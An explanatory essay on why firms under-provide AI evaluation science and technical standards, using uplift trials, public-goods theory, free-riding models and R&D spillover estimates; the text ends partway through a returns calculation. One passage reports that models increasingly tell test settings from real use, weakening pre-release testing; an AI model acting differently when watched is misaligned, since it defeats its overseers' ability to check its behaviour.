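# Public goods in AI safety research: why firms under-provide evaluation science and technical standards

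## What evaluation science and technical standards are, and which parts are public goods

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Part of it is evaluation, which means testing what a system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, evaluate their own products, and third-party evaluators test systems they did not build. Both use evaluation science, the shared methods, data and statistics that make evaluations valid and comparable. Some of those methods are written into technical standards, which are agreed specifications of a measurement, test method, performance level, interface or process. Many people benefit from this work without paying for it, and economists have long argued that firms supply too little of anything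 with that property. The argument applies to only some parts of evaluation work.

### A better test, and who gains from it

Suppose a frontier developer wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person carry out a dangerous biology lab procedure. The model scores well on the firm's existing multiple-choice test, but that does not show that a novice with the model would get further than a novice with a search engine. The firm's researchers therefore design a better test. They recruit 80 volunteers to attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills. Half the volunteers can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Graders mark the results without knowing which group each volunteer was in. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift".

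The firm, which alone paid to develop the design, gains a sounder basis for deciding whether to release the model. Once the researchers publish, its rivals still have to pay for their own trials, but they skip the months of failed pilots that taught the first firm which stand-in task to use. Government testers can adopt the design. Hospitals and banks that buy AI systems can compare results across suppliers, and people who have never bought an AI product are safer if a dangerous model stays off the market.

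### Running a test and knowing how to test

Suppose 12 of the 40 volunteers with only the internet succeed, and 18 of the 40 with the model. The uplift is 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points. The usual 95% interval around that figure is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.21

so the true uplift could lie anywhere from −6 to +36 points, and the firm cannot tell whether its model helps at all. With 400 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 8 to 22 points, and now it can.

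Running this trial on one model is testing. Evaluation science studies how to run such trials well. Researchers might find that 40 people per group are too few, that performance on the harmless task does or does not predict performance on the dangerous one, or that volunteers need a week's practice with the model before the comparison is informative. The test result applies to one model and becomes outdated when the firm replaces that model, but the method carries over to the next model and to other firms' models.

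### Five kinds of technical standard

Once several laboratories use a method, somebody may write it down as a standard. The word covers two rather different things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, separates physical measurement standards, such as those for mass, length and time, from documentary standards, which specify characteristics of products, processes and testing. AI evaluation has no reference weight to keep in a vault, so the standards at issue here are documents. They come in five kinds, and the uplift trial could give rise to all of them:

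- A measurement standard fixes what the quantity is. It might define uplift as the difference in success rate between people with and without the model, in percentage points, with a 95% interval.
- A test method standard fixes how to obtain the number: how many volunteers, how much practice, which tools the model may use, how the graders work.
- A performance standard sets a level to reach or stay below. One could require that the top of the uplift interval lie under five points before general release.
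- An interface standard concerns compatibility where systems connect, as Croatia's national standards body puts it in HZN's *Types of standards*. For AI this could be a common format in which test software sends a task to any developer's model and records the reply.
- A process standard sets requirements for what an organisation does, for instance that it finish the trial before release, keep the records and report the result to a named officer.

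The order in which people write test methods and performance requirements matters. When NIST staff develop voluntary standards for police equipment such as bullet-resistant vests, they examine samples in the laboratory to find the key attributes, develop test methods, and then set a minimum performance requirement for each attribute. If someone set the five-point ceiling first and left firms to test against it with 40 volunteers per group, nearly every model would fail. Even for a model that gave no help, the interval for its effect would typically reach up to about 20 points if 30% of volunteers succeeded without it.

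In *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, Tassey (1999), an economist at NIST, distinguishes standards that prescribe a design from those that set a level of performance. He argues that design-based standards restrict innovation more. A rule that developers must remove certain texts from their training data prescribes a design, whereas a ceiling on uplift sets a level of performance and lets developers choose how to meet it. Tassey also points out that standardisation can happen without a formal document. If every developer reports scores on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), that benchmark is in effect a standard, whoever wrote it.

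### Rivalry, excludability and the sorting of outputs

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if the owner can in practice keep out people who have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples of the four possible combinations. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are rival but it is hard to keep people from fishing them. A satellite network is a club good because members can share it without using it up, but the operator can shut others out. A stable climate is a public good, neither rival nor excludable.

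An externality is an effect of one party's action on others that no payment reflects. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) gives a harmful example, in which AI developers profit from text on the public web while its declining quality harms everyone who uses the web. Externalities can also be beneficial, and the benefit that a firm's research brings to others who don't pay for it is called a spillover. Free-riding is relying on others to pay for something one also benefits from. It doesn't require bad faith. A rival that copies the design in the uplift paper is using it as researchers hope readers will use their papers.

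Rivalry is mostly a property of the good itself, while excludability is often a choice. The firm in the example could have kept its trial design secret. The design would have been just as reusable, but no one else could have used it. So the public can go without a useful method either because no firm develops it or because a firm develops it and keeps it secret. A research subsidy addresses only the first problem unless the funder requires publication.

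| Item | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a firm's own model | Yes: the staff time and computing power serve that model | Yes | Private |
| Method a firm keeps secret | No | Yes, while the secret holds | Club, with one member |
| Published method | No | No | Public |
| Public benchmark | Scores: no. Questions: yes, once models train on them | No | Public at first, then closer to common |
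| Held-out items | Scores: no. Questions: yes, with exposure | Yes | Club, with a limited life |
| Open-source test software | No, though its maintainers' time is scarce | No | Public |
| Incident database (a record of AI failures and near misses) | No | Only if access is for members | Public or club |
| Text of a standard | No | Yes if the publisher charges for copies | Club or public |
| Public trust in the industry | Yes: one firm's accident leaves less for all | No | Common |

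Several of these entries could change if the owner decided to open or restrict access. An incident database that is open to everyone is a public good, but it becomes a club good if the owner charges a membership fee. Firms may well report more candidly to a club, so open access is not obviously better. Some publishers also sell the text of their standards, even though it costs nothing to copy.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and run, is one of the clearest public goods in the field. Blomquist and colleagues observe that people can share such evaluation tools widely without reducing their value, but that the tools need active maintenance in a way that natural public goods such as clean air do not. Maintainers have time to answer only a limited number of bug reports.

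Public trust in AI is a common-pool resource, like a fish stock. Careful firms can't stop a careless rival from benefiting from the trust they have earned, and an accident at the careless firm reduces trust in all of them. Firms therefore share an interest in one another's safety, though each still has a reason to leave the expense to the others.

### Why test items wear out

Benchmarks and held-out items are hard to place in the table because "using" them can mean reading the scores or testing models on the questions. A hospital can read that a model scored 40% on a benchmark without making the score less informative to the next reader. But a score is evidence of a model's general ability only if the model has not already seen the questions. If a model would answer 40% of fresh questions correctly, but has memorised the answers to 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions from its training data,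 its expected score is (50 × 1 + 150 × 0.4)/200 = 55%. This can happen without cheating, because developers gather training text from the public web, which includes public benchmarks. A developer can try to filter the questions out, but outsiders have no easy way to check that it did.

Held-out items are test items that their owner keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. They stay useful longer than published ones, but they also lose value with use, because an outside tester usually has to send the questions for a commercial model to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from looking for faulty questions or repeating the test. For dangerous tasks, there is a separate reason to accept this drawback, because a detailed set of questions about growing a pathogen already goes part of the way toward a set of instructions.

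The Broker, a magazine on development, classes clean air as an impure public good, meaning one with only one of the two public properties. No one can stop others from using it, but beyond a certain point traffic and industry pollute it, and one party's use then leaves less for others. A public benchmark is similar, because anyone can read it but training on it makes it less useful to others as a test. Test items therefore have a limited life, while the statistics of a well-designed uplift trial remain valid however many people use them. A funder's budget for test items has to include their replacements.

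### Standards as public, collective and private goods

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger classified standards in his 1983 article "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods". *Between public and private* (Bunduchi, Williams and Graham, 2004) quotes his definition of a public standard as one that everyone may use, and whose use by one party does not reduce the amount available to others. A unit of length qualifies, and so would a freely published definition of uplift. Kindleberger's title also names collective and private goods, and there are good examples of each.

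A group can produce a standard for itself. Bunduchi and colleagues describe how private consortia of firms took over much standard-setting in information technology during the 1990s because official bodies were slow. The resulting standards stay non-rival but become partly excludable, which makes them club goods. Their case study is Origo, a consortium that wrote data-exchange standards for British life insurance and pensions. Anyone could join for an annual fee, and 410 organisations had. Insurers made up only 6% of the members, but the forum that set business priorities was restricted to the 19 insurers that paid a much larger sponsor's fee. Insurers also held 8 of the 15 seats on the group that set technical strategy, and Origo's employees held three more.

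A standard can be free for anyone to use even if few people were able to help write it. If a handful of frontier developers wrote the test method for uplift and gave it away, it would fully pass Kindleberger's test, but small firms, outside evaluators and the public might have had no say in what counts as dangerous. This distinction between using a standard and writing it holds even though Origo is a single case from an industry that has little in common with AI. Bunduchi and colleagues also see an advantage in consortia, because a standard written by the firms that will use it is less likely to be ignored.

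A standard can also produce private gains. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, discusses a connector standard for early microcomputers. It specified the function of each pin, and that choice could favour one manufacturer's design over another's. Berg therefore compares a standard to a potentially private good whose ownership technical committees assign. Similarly, an AI test that gives every model one hour and no software tools will favour some developers' models over others.

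Tassey's classification of standards helps predict where such fights break out. Product-element standards fix some attribute of the product itself, and the firm that controls the underlying technology can profit from that. Nonproduct standards, which include measurement and test methods, tend to be competitively neutral, at least within one industry. Their technical basis has a large public-good content, "although not total", so supplying it often takes both industry and government. Tassey regards basic physical standards as pure public goods, which government provides entirely. He worked for the agency that supplies much of this infrastructure, and his finding that underinvestment in it is common suits his employer, but the classification does not depend on that finding. It is weaker for AI because it assumes neutrality. If two AI developers agree on how to measure dangerous uplift, their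 choice of method may determine which of them can release its next model, whereas two semiconductor firms that agree on how to measure the width of a circuit line give neither an advantage.

### Whether "AI safety" as a whole is a public good

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, applies the label to "friendly AI" as a whole, meaning safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity. It describes a public good, roughly, as something desirable that private companies are likely to undersupply or not supply at all. That makes "firms undersupply public goods" true by definition, so the claim can't show whether firms undersupply test methods. Rivalry and excludability are more useful criteria here because they can be checked without knowing how much firms spend.

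The more useful part of Wulfsohn's essay applies a classification from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. Asteroid defence needs a single best effort, so one capable country is enough. Disease eradication depends on the weakest link, and slowing climate change depends on everyone's combined effort. Nuclear non-proliferation requires mutual restraint. Standards for measuring time require coordination, which means countries doing the same thing. Wulfsohn puts the technical problems of controlling a superintelligence under single best effort, and avoiding a race to build one under mutual restraint. He assumes that governments lead AI development, though he acknowledges that they did not in 2016, and they still do not in 2026.

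Barrett's types distinguish producing knowledge from agreeing on a standard. Knowledge falls under single best effort, so one good team can devise the uplift trial for everybody, provided someone pays the team. Agreeing on one version of the trial is coordination, which in Barrett's scheme needs a common choice and enough participants, but no shared financing. Blomquist and colleagues, who use three of the types, instead place the joint development of safety assessment standards under combined effort, partly because developers might move to countries with lighter rules. That concern is about compliance with a compulsory standard, and Barrett's placement seems to fit writing and choosing a standard better.

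The Blomquist paper is also the fullest discussion of whether the label "public good" suits AI safety in general. Its sixteen authors come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI and other institutions, and a note says that not all of them agree with every point. They make the familiar argument that safety is undersupplied because everyone benefits from it while the firm that takes the precautions bears the costs. They support this with analogies to climate change and to medical supplies during COVID-19, but give no measurements of what AI firms spend. They then raise doubts about their own framing, which are more valuable to a funder than the argument for undersupply.

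One reason to doubt that evaluation science is a public good is that its inputs (computing power, research funding and specialised staff) are rival and excludable. An engineer who spends the year on one laboratory's tests is unavailable to the others, even if the resulting knowledge is free to all. Blomquist and colleagues therefore separate the core good, a world in which AI systems are safe, from the tools that help to bring it about, which may be excludable or rival.

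Safety work and capability work also overlap. A technique that makes a model's inner workings easier to read can improve oversight and can also help to build a stronger model, so states that see each other as rivals may not want to share it. The authors list testing protocols for safety properties as work that can be clearly separated from capabilities, and evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning as work that cannot. The uplift trial, which needs volunteers and graders, fits fairly comfortably in the first group, while an automated test in which one advanced model probes another belongs in the second.

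They also worry that calling safety a global public good suggests that everybody should contribute, which may take pressure off the few firms and states that build the most dangerous systems. It could also reduce private spending if firms expect to have to give away what they pay to discover. The risk is real, but it comes from applying the label to all of safety at once. A firm has the same duty to test its own model before release even if the design of the test is a public good.

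Blomquist and colleagues compare documents from July to September 2024 that apply the label "public good" to a wide range of things. A meeting of AI scientists in Venice applied it to safety measures and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, applied it to scientific understanding. A report released in Shanghai stressed the capacity to govern, and a United Nations advisory body included nearly all of these along with infrastructure for development. Some of these things are public goods and some are not, and they would need different funders.

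The label "public good" therefore applies to particular outputs, and anyone deciding what to fund has to ask about rivalry and excludability item by item. The firm with the uplift trial might ask a foundation for a grant for "safety research". Salaries for staff who will test its next model are a private cost of selling that model. Paying for the trial design would fund a public good if the grant requires publication, and would otherwise be a gift to the firm. Whether 300 held-out questions are a public good depends on who will keep them and which other testers may use them, and the foundation should also ask how soon they will need replacing. Drafting time for a standard is harder to judge. The foundation would want to know how much readers will have to pay for the text and who else has a seat on the committee.

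## Working out how much firms supply when each can rely on the others

A foundation considering funding the uplift trial needs to know how much of the cost firms would have covered anyway. Developers gain from shared test methods, so they will pay for some of them. Public goods theory gives a way to estimate how much they will pay and to compare that amount with what would be best for everyone.

### The Samuelson condition

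With a private good such as a server, a firm keeps buying until the next one is worth no more to it than the price. The next dollar spent on a published test method brings a small gain to every user at once, so its value is the sum of those gains. Samuelson (1954), in *The pure theory of public expenditure*, turned this into a rule: supply a public good until everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal its marginal cost. In symbols,

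MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

where G is the amount of the good, MBᵢ is what party i gains from one more unit, and MC is what that unit costs. Samuelson later traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

The rule assumes that raising the money does not lead people to work or invest less. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states it only for taxes without this effect, called non-distortionary taxes.

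### Five equal firms

Suppose five frontier developers can use the same test methods, and spending G million dollars a year on those methods is worth 20 ln G million dollars to each developer. The logarithm makes returns diminish. Each doubling of G is worth about $14 million more to each firm, and the next dollar is worth 20/G dollars. These figures are invented, and the formula makes no sense for spending close to zero, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

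A firm acting alone adds money only while the next dollar is worth at least a dollar to it. That value, 20/G, falls to one dollar at G = 20, so no firm has a reason to add anything once total spending reaches $20 million. The calculation determines only the total, so each firm might pay $4 million or one might pay all $20 million.

If the five firms could sign a binding agreement, they would count one another's gains. Their combined marginal benefit is 100/G, so they would spend 100. People outside the industry also benefit, by 100 ln G in this example. Samuelson's condition includes their benefit, which gives 200/G = 1, so the best amount for everyone combined is 200. If taxes paid for the whole amount and each dollar of tax did 25 cents of damage to the economy, the best amount would fall to 160.

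Firms acting alone therefore supply a tenth of the best amount, and under a perfect agreement they would supply half. Counting everyone's gains and subtracting the cost, going from 20 to 100 adds about $242 million a year, while going from 100 to 200 adds only about $39 million. With these numbers, a funder who could get the firms to cooperate would achieve most of the possible net gain without buying any test methods.

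Adding more firms would not close the gap. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when participants are identical, the total they supply stays constant as their number grows, while the best total rises. Ten such developers would still supply 20, although the best total for the group would be 200.

### One firm that gains more than the rest

If the firms differ, the same spending might be worth 40 ln G to the largest developer, 20 ln G to each of two mid-sized ones and 10 ln G to each of two small ones. The weights still add up to 100, so the cooperative amount is still 100 and the social optimum is still 200. On its own, the largest firm would spend until 40/G = 1, or G = 40. At that point another dollar is worth only 50 cents to a mid-sized firm and 25 cents to a small one, so they pay nothing and the largest firm pays the entire 40.

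Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry based on his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". He adds that the pattern is less extreme after accounting for how wealth affects demand and for the private benefits of contributing. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted that alliances would spend too little and that their larger members would pay more than a proportional share. They presented supporting data from NATO and the United Nations.

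Inequality doubles the total here, from 20 to 40. An industry with one dominant developer may therefore supply more shared evaluation work than an industry of equal firms, even though its contributions are less even.

The largest firm does better if it can commit irrevocably, before the other firms decide, to paying nothing. The two middling firms then supply 20 between them, and the largest firm gets 40 ln 20, or about $120 million of value, for free. When it pays for 40 itself, it gets about $108 million after costs. Varian proves that when participants' efforts add up, letting them act in turn rather than at the same time never raises the total and can lower it. The commitment works only if the other firms believe it, and they have reason to doubt it, because the largest firm would gain by adding more once they have spent their 20.

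### What happens when public money arrives

A government now spends 30 on the same methods. The largest firm still wants a total of 40, so it cuts its own spending to 10. This is crowding out, a fall in private spending caused by public spending on the same thing.

| Public money ($m) | Largest firm pays | Other firms pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
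| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The first $40 million of public money replaces what the largest firm would have spent, so it funds no additional test methods. A public budget of $100 million therefore raises total spending by $60 million.

In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) find the general result that a small transfer of wealth among contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own contribution. The total stays the same because those who gain money raise their contributions by as much as those who lose it cut theirs. In *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) explain that if a government taxes givers a fixed sum each and spends the money on the public good, their private contributions fall by the full amount of the tax.

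That version depends on who pays the tax. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that the total stays the same only if the money moves among people who already contribute and all of them keep contributing. When non-contributors pay, a household that contributes is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on the public good. A profit-maximising firm does not contribute more when it becomes richer, so crowding out in the five-firm example is complete whoever pays the tax.

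The most important assumption is that public and private work are perfect substitutes. This is reasonable if a government laboratory writes the same sort of biology questions a developer's staff would have written, but much less reasonable for independent testing. A hospital that doubts a developer's report on its own model will not be reassured by a second report from the same developer, but an outsider's report might help.

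Suppose the largest firm treats each public dollar as a replacement for s dollars of its own. With 30 of public money, it pays 40 − 30s, which gives the 10 in the table when s = 1. At s = 0.5 the firm pays 25 and the two together spend 55. At s = 0 it keeps paying 40 and they spend 70. A funder can therefore limit crowding out by choosing work that a developer cannot do for itself. Public work could also increase private spending, for instance if a government's reference data made each firm's own trials more informative, but the five-firm model does not include this effect.

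Other assumptions can fail too. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) give two cases in which government spending changes the total: when people get satisfaction from giving, and when someone benefits more from their own contribution than from other people's. The second case fits evaluation work well, because staff who build a test learn things about it that no publication conveys. The example also assumes that every firm knows what the others stand to gain. Barbieri and Malueg drop this assumption and find that a public dollar can displace less than, exactly, or more than a dollar of private money.

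Matching payments can raise total spending where a fixed grant would not. If the government pays half of every dollar that the largest firm spends on shared methods, the next dollar costs the firm only 50 cents, so the firm keeps spending until 40/G = 0.5. The total rises to 80, of which the firm and the government pay 40 each. The same 40 given as a fixed grant would have left the total at 40. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that small matching grants leave everyone better off if everyone is a contributor, and may do so even when some are not. The lecture notes warn that the total doesn't change if the contributors' own taxes pay for the subsidy and they take this into account. It is also hard to police what counts as shared work, and a firm would be tempted to submit the bill for testing its next product.

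### Adding up, weakest link and best shot

So far we have assumed that a dollar from one firm adds as much to the public good as a dollar from another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. In the "weakest-link" case, the amount provided is the smallest contribution, and in the "best-shot" case it is the largest. Varian illustrates the three cases with a city whose safety may depend on the total strength of one wall, on that wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

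With the same unequal firms and the same benefit formulas, the three cases come out quite differently:

| How contributions combine | Firms acting alone | Best for everyone | AI safety work that comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 40 in total, from the largest firm | 200 in total | Collecting test results and incident reports |
| Only the largest counts | One project of 40, or of 20 | One project of 200 | Designing a test method |
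| Only the smallest counts | At most 10 each | 40 each | Preventing an accident that harms the whole industry |

Method development is close to best shot, Barrett's "single best effort", because four mediocre designs for an uplift trial add little to one excellent one. Varian treats this case as equivalent to the adding-up case, in which the keenest participant does all the work. However, the five-firm example has a second equilibrium, in which a middling firm pays instead. If that firm has already paid for a project of 20, the largest firm can't top it up. It would have to pay for a separate project of 40 from the beginning, and it does better using the existing one for free.

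A modest public programme that duplicates the leading firm's work can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the largest firm is running a $40 million project, and the government sets up a separate team with a budget of $30 million. The firm would gain about $108 million from its own project, after costs, but 40 ln 30, or about $136 million, from using the government's method for free, so it closes its project. The best available method then comes from a $30 million project instead of a $40 million one. Any public team with a budget between roughly $15 million and $40 million has this effect. A grant that enlarges the best existing team, or a public team big enough to surpass it, avoids the problem.

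Real projects borrow from one another, so the example overstates the danger. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study intermediate cases, which they call "better-shot" and "weaker-link". In a better-shot case, the largest contribution matters most but the others still help, which seems to describe evaluation research best.

Incident prevention is closer to a weakest-link good when one developer's accident could bring harm or emergency restrictions on all of them. If the five firms were equal, each would be willing to spend up to 20 on precautions, which is also the level they would choose together, as Varian shows for identical participants. The public's interest in avoiding accidents raises the best level to 40. With unequal firms, the two small ones stop at 10, and the others have no reason to spend more. Spending can be lower still, because any lower level that every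 firm expects of the others is also an equilibrium.

A grant doesn't help much here, because if the government gave each small firm 10 for precautions, the firm would stop spending its own 10. Varian looks at legal liability instead. He finds that strict liability, under which a firm pays for damage however careful it was, does not in general produce the right level of care in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if its care fell below a set level, can do so. Courts can apply such a rule only if somebody has defined adequate care, and a performance or process standard is one way to define it.

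Public trust in the industry is better described as a weaker-link good. Customers can partly tell firms apart, so a careful firm keeps some of the benefit of its own record.

Laboratory evidence supports Hirshleifer's ordering of the cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute in sequence under all three rules. Their results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot. They also observe that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Unlike the participants, firms answer to shareholders, so the ordering probably carries over to them better than the low level of free-riding does. If the ordering does carry over, outside money for method development is harder for firms to replace than outside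 money for precautions.

### When a method also helps competitors

The firms in the example don't mind who else benefits, but frontier developers compete with each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines how competition affects safety spending. All three authors listed OpenAI, itself a developer, as their affiliation. The paper considers a race in which each firm values first place above second. A firm that cuts its safety spending to go faster improves its own position and worsens everyone else's, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. If they all do so, they finish in much the same order as before, with riskier systems.

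Askell and colleagues observe that late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research, and that competition can make researchers or their managers reluctant to publish results early, or at all. They don't calculate how this affects the value of a shared method, but the five-firm example can be extended to do so. Suppose the largest developer loses r dollars for every dollar its rivals gain. The rivals gain 60 ln G in total, so shared methods are now worth (40 − 60r) ln G to the largest developer. It spends 25 on them instead of 40 if r is 0.25, 10 if r is 0.5, and nothing if r is two-thirds.

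Sharing stops being worthwhile sooner for equal firms, at r = 0.25, because each gains 20 ln G while its four rivals together gain 80 ln G. This fits Askell and colleagues' view that close competition among leading firms makes cooperation harder. A dominant firm may therefore supply more partly because it doesn't have to worry about the firms behind it.

Total spending on evaluation is a poor guide to whether the public good is in short supply, because firms can also spend money on methods they keep secret. If all five firms do this, they spend $40 million, $20 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million. The total is $100 million, the same as under full cooperation. But a small firm then tests its models with a $10 million method instead of a $100 million one, and a government tester or a hospital has no access to any of the methods.

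The rivalry term r can also be negative. When an accident at one developer would hurt the rest, a firm benefits from giving away a method that makes a careless rival safer. Whether sharing is worthwhile then depends largely on how the rival uses the method. A firm gains from sharing a test that helps the rival find a dangerous flaw, but not one that mainly helps it release a strong model two months earlier. Appropriability, which is how much of a method's value a firm can collect for itself, depends on similar details.

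### A small group that keeps meeting

The free-riding result assumes that firms choose only once and independently of each other. But frontier developers are few and deal with each other year after year, which ought to make cooperation easier. Olson argues that a sufficiently small group with time to bargain will normally obtain the collective good by voluntary agreement. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which gives a rough idea of the number of firms involved. These documents describe how a firm plans to manage risks as its models improve, and most such efforts remain voluntary. Twelve is small by Olson's standards, but the frameworks are weak evidence of cooperation on methods because each one mainly concerns the firm's own products.

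Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Test methods need constant renewal, so the question of who pays for it keeps coming up.

Repetition helps because cheating this year can end the agreement next year. Suppose the five equal developers agree to pay $20 million each. Every firm gains about $72 million a year after costs. A firm that secretly pays nothing gains about $88 million, because the other four still spend $80 million. If the agreement then collapses and each firm goes back to paying $4 million, each gains about $56 million a year. Cheating therefore brings a firm an extra $16 million once and costs it about $16 million in every later year. A firm will keep to the agreement if it values next year's profit at roughly half of this year's or more, as nearly any firm that expects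 to stay in business does.

Askell and colleagues put the choice in a single round as an inequality. Cooperation is rational for a firm if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the chance that the other side cooperates, a is the firm's payoff if both do, b its payoff if it cooperates alone, c its payoff if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and d its payoff if neither cooperates. In the example a is 72 and c is 88, so even complete trust (p = 1) is not enough. Something has to reduce the reward for cheating or increase the reward for cooperating, and repeated dealings are one way to do it. The authors accordingly warn that one-round examples make the outlook seem worse than it is.

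Askell and colleagues also identify conditions under which repeated interaction would fail to sustain cooperation. If AI progress becomes very rapid, or one firm expects a decisive lead, there may be no future cooperation worth protecting. An agreement to "develop responsibly" may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a rival has broken it. Payments into a shared fund are easier to observe than the quality of a firm's internal work, which favours agreements about money. Askell and colleagues contrast the US nuclear industry's inspection body with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

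Differences in firm size also complicate the bargain. In the unequal example, suppose the firms agree to spend $100 million and divide the cost in proportion to their benefits. A middling firm would net about $72 million, slightly less than the $74 million it gets now by letting the largest firm pay for $40 million of work, and the small firms would also lose slightly. Every firm gains if the largest pays $50 million, the middling ones $17 million each and the small ones $8 million each. But the largest firm would then pay more than its proportional share, which would look unfair to it. The firms would also stop at $100 million, because they have no reason to count the benefits to the public.

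Large firms sometimes ask governments to step in. In 2018, as Askell and colleagues mention, Microsoft called for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. A request for a better-funded government tester would instead ask the state to spend money without binding the firm to anything. The five-firm model predicts such a request, because the largest developer saves a dollar for each of the first 40 million dollars the government spends, while the other firms gain nothing until the budget exceeds $40 million. The firm could therefore be responding to a real shortage of testing, or it could want the government to pay for testing it would otherwise fund itself. Asking for a rule that binds the firm itself is somewhat better evidence that it wants more safety work in total, although a large firm may also favour rules that its smaller rivals can't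 afford to follow.

How much a developer would cut its own spending on shared methods if it received public money is an empirical question. To learn more, the government could require the firm to disclose what it now spends before paying it. It could also make part of the money conditional on that spending not falling.

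## Finding why a firm earns little from evaluation work that others can use

The five-firm example assumed a gain for each developer from shared test methods. The actual gain depends on how much of a method's value the developer can turn into its own sales, savings or reputation. Since the 1950s, economists have asked how much of the value of research a firm can capture, and much of their reasoning applies to evaluation work.

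### Cheap to copy and hard to sell

Richard Nelson's essay *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* sums up the argument of his 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research": basic research makes other inventions possible, and the range of those inventions is hard to predict but often large. A firm that pays for the research therefore can't count on the inventions falling within its own business. For instance, a finding about how much practice volunteers need before an uplift trial might be most valuable to a company that tests tutoring software.

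Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked more generally why markets handle knowledge badly. Knowledge costs a lot to produce and very little to pass on. Once it exists, society benefits most if its price is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. An owner who charges more soon loses control of it, because any buyer can copy and resell it. The owner can keep it secret instead, but then nobody else can use it, even though others might use it better. Secrecy doesn't last either, because using the information reveals part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

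Buyers also have trouble judging what a design is worth before they pay for it. Suppose the firm with the uplift trial offers its unpublished design to a rival for $1 million. The rival wants to see the design before paying, but once it has seen the design it has no need to pay. If it must decide without seeing the design, it may offer what such designs have been worth on average, which is too little for an unusually good one.

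Legal protection solves only part of this problem. In Arrow's hypothetical example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason would owe the discoverer something, and so would the next researcher who tries related metals because of the result. No workable patent law could keep track of such debts. Nelson (2006) adds in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, the conference version of his essay, that a patent on something used mainly in further research can slow progress, because the holder can exclude competing researchers. A patent on a definition of uplift would have the same drawback.

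Arrow concluded that a market economy will invest too little in research because research is risky, because firms can collect only part of its value, and because the same information costs no more to use in a large operation than in a small one. He expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research.

Nelson came to think that "market failure" was too narrow a view. Universities and public laboratories have their own ways of choosing problems and sharing results, and market failure doesn't explain how well these institutions work. A funder who accepts Arrow's argument still has to find out whether a particular university, agency or nonprofit would do the work better than a developer.

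### Measured returns to research

The gap between private and public returns is hard to estimate because one firm's research affects other firms in two opposite ways. It gives useful ideas to firms that work with similar technology, and it takes customers from firms that sell similar products. If the loss of customers were the larger effect, firms might be doing too much research.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen devised a way to separate the two effects in 2013. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied it to 1,985 listed US companies with data up to 2015. They measured two firms' closeness in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they hold, and their closeness in the market by comparing the industries they sell in. For each firm, they added up every other firm's accumulated research spending, weighted once by closeness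 in technology and once by closeness in the market. They then estimated how the firm's output and market value change with each total. Because booming demand can raise research and output together, they also used differences in tax credits, which change the cost of research for reasons unrelated to demand.

The returns follow from a short calculation:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) ≈ 57.7%

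private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) ≈ 13.6%

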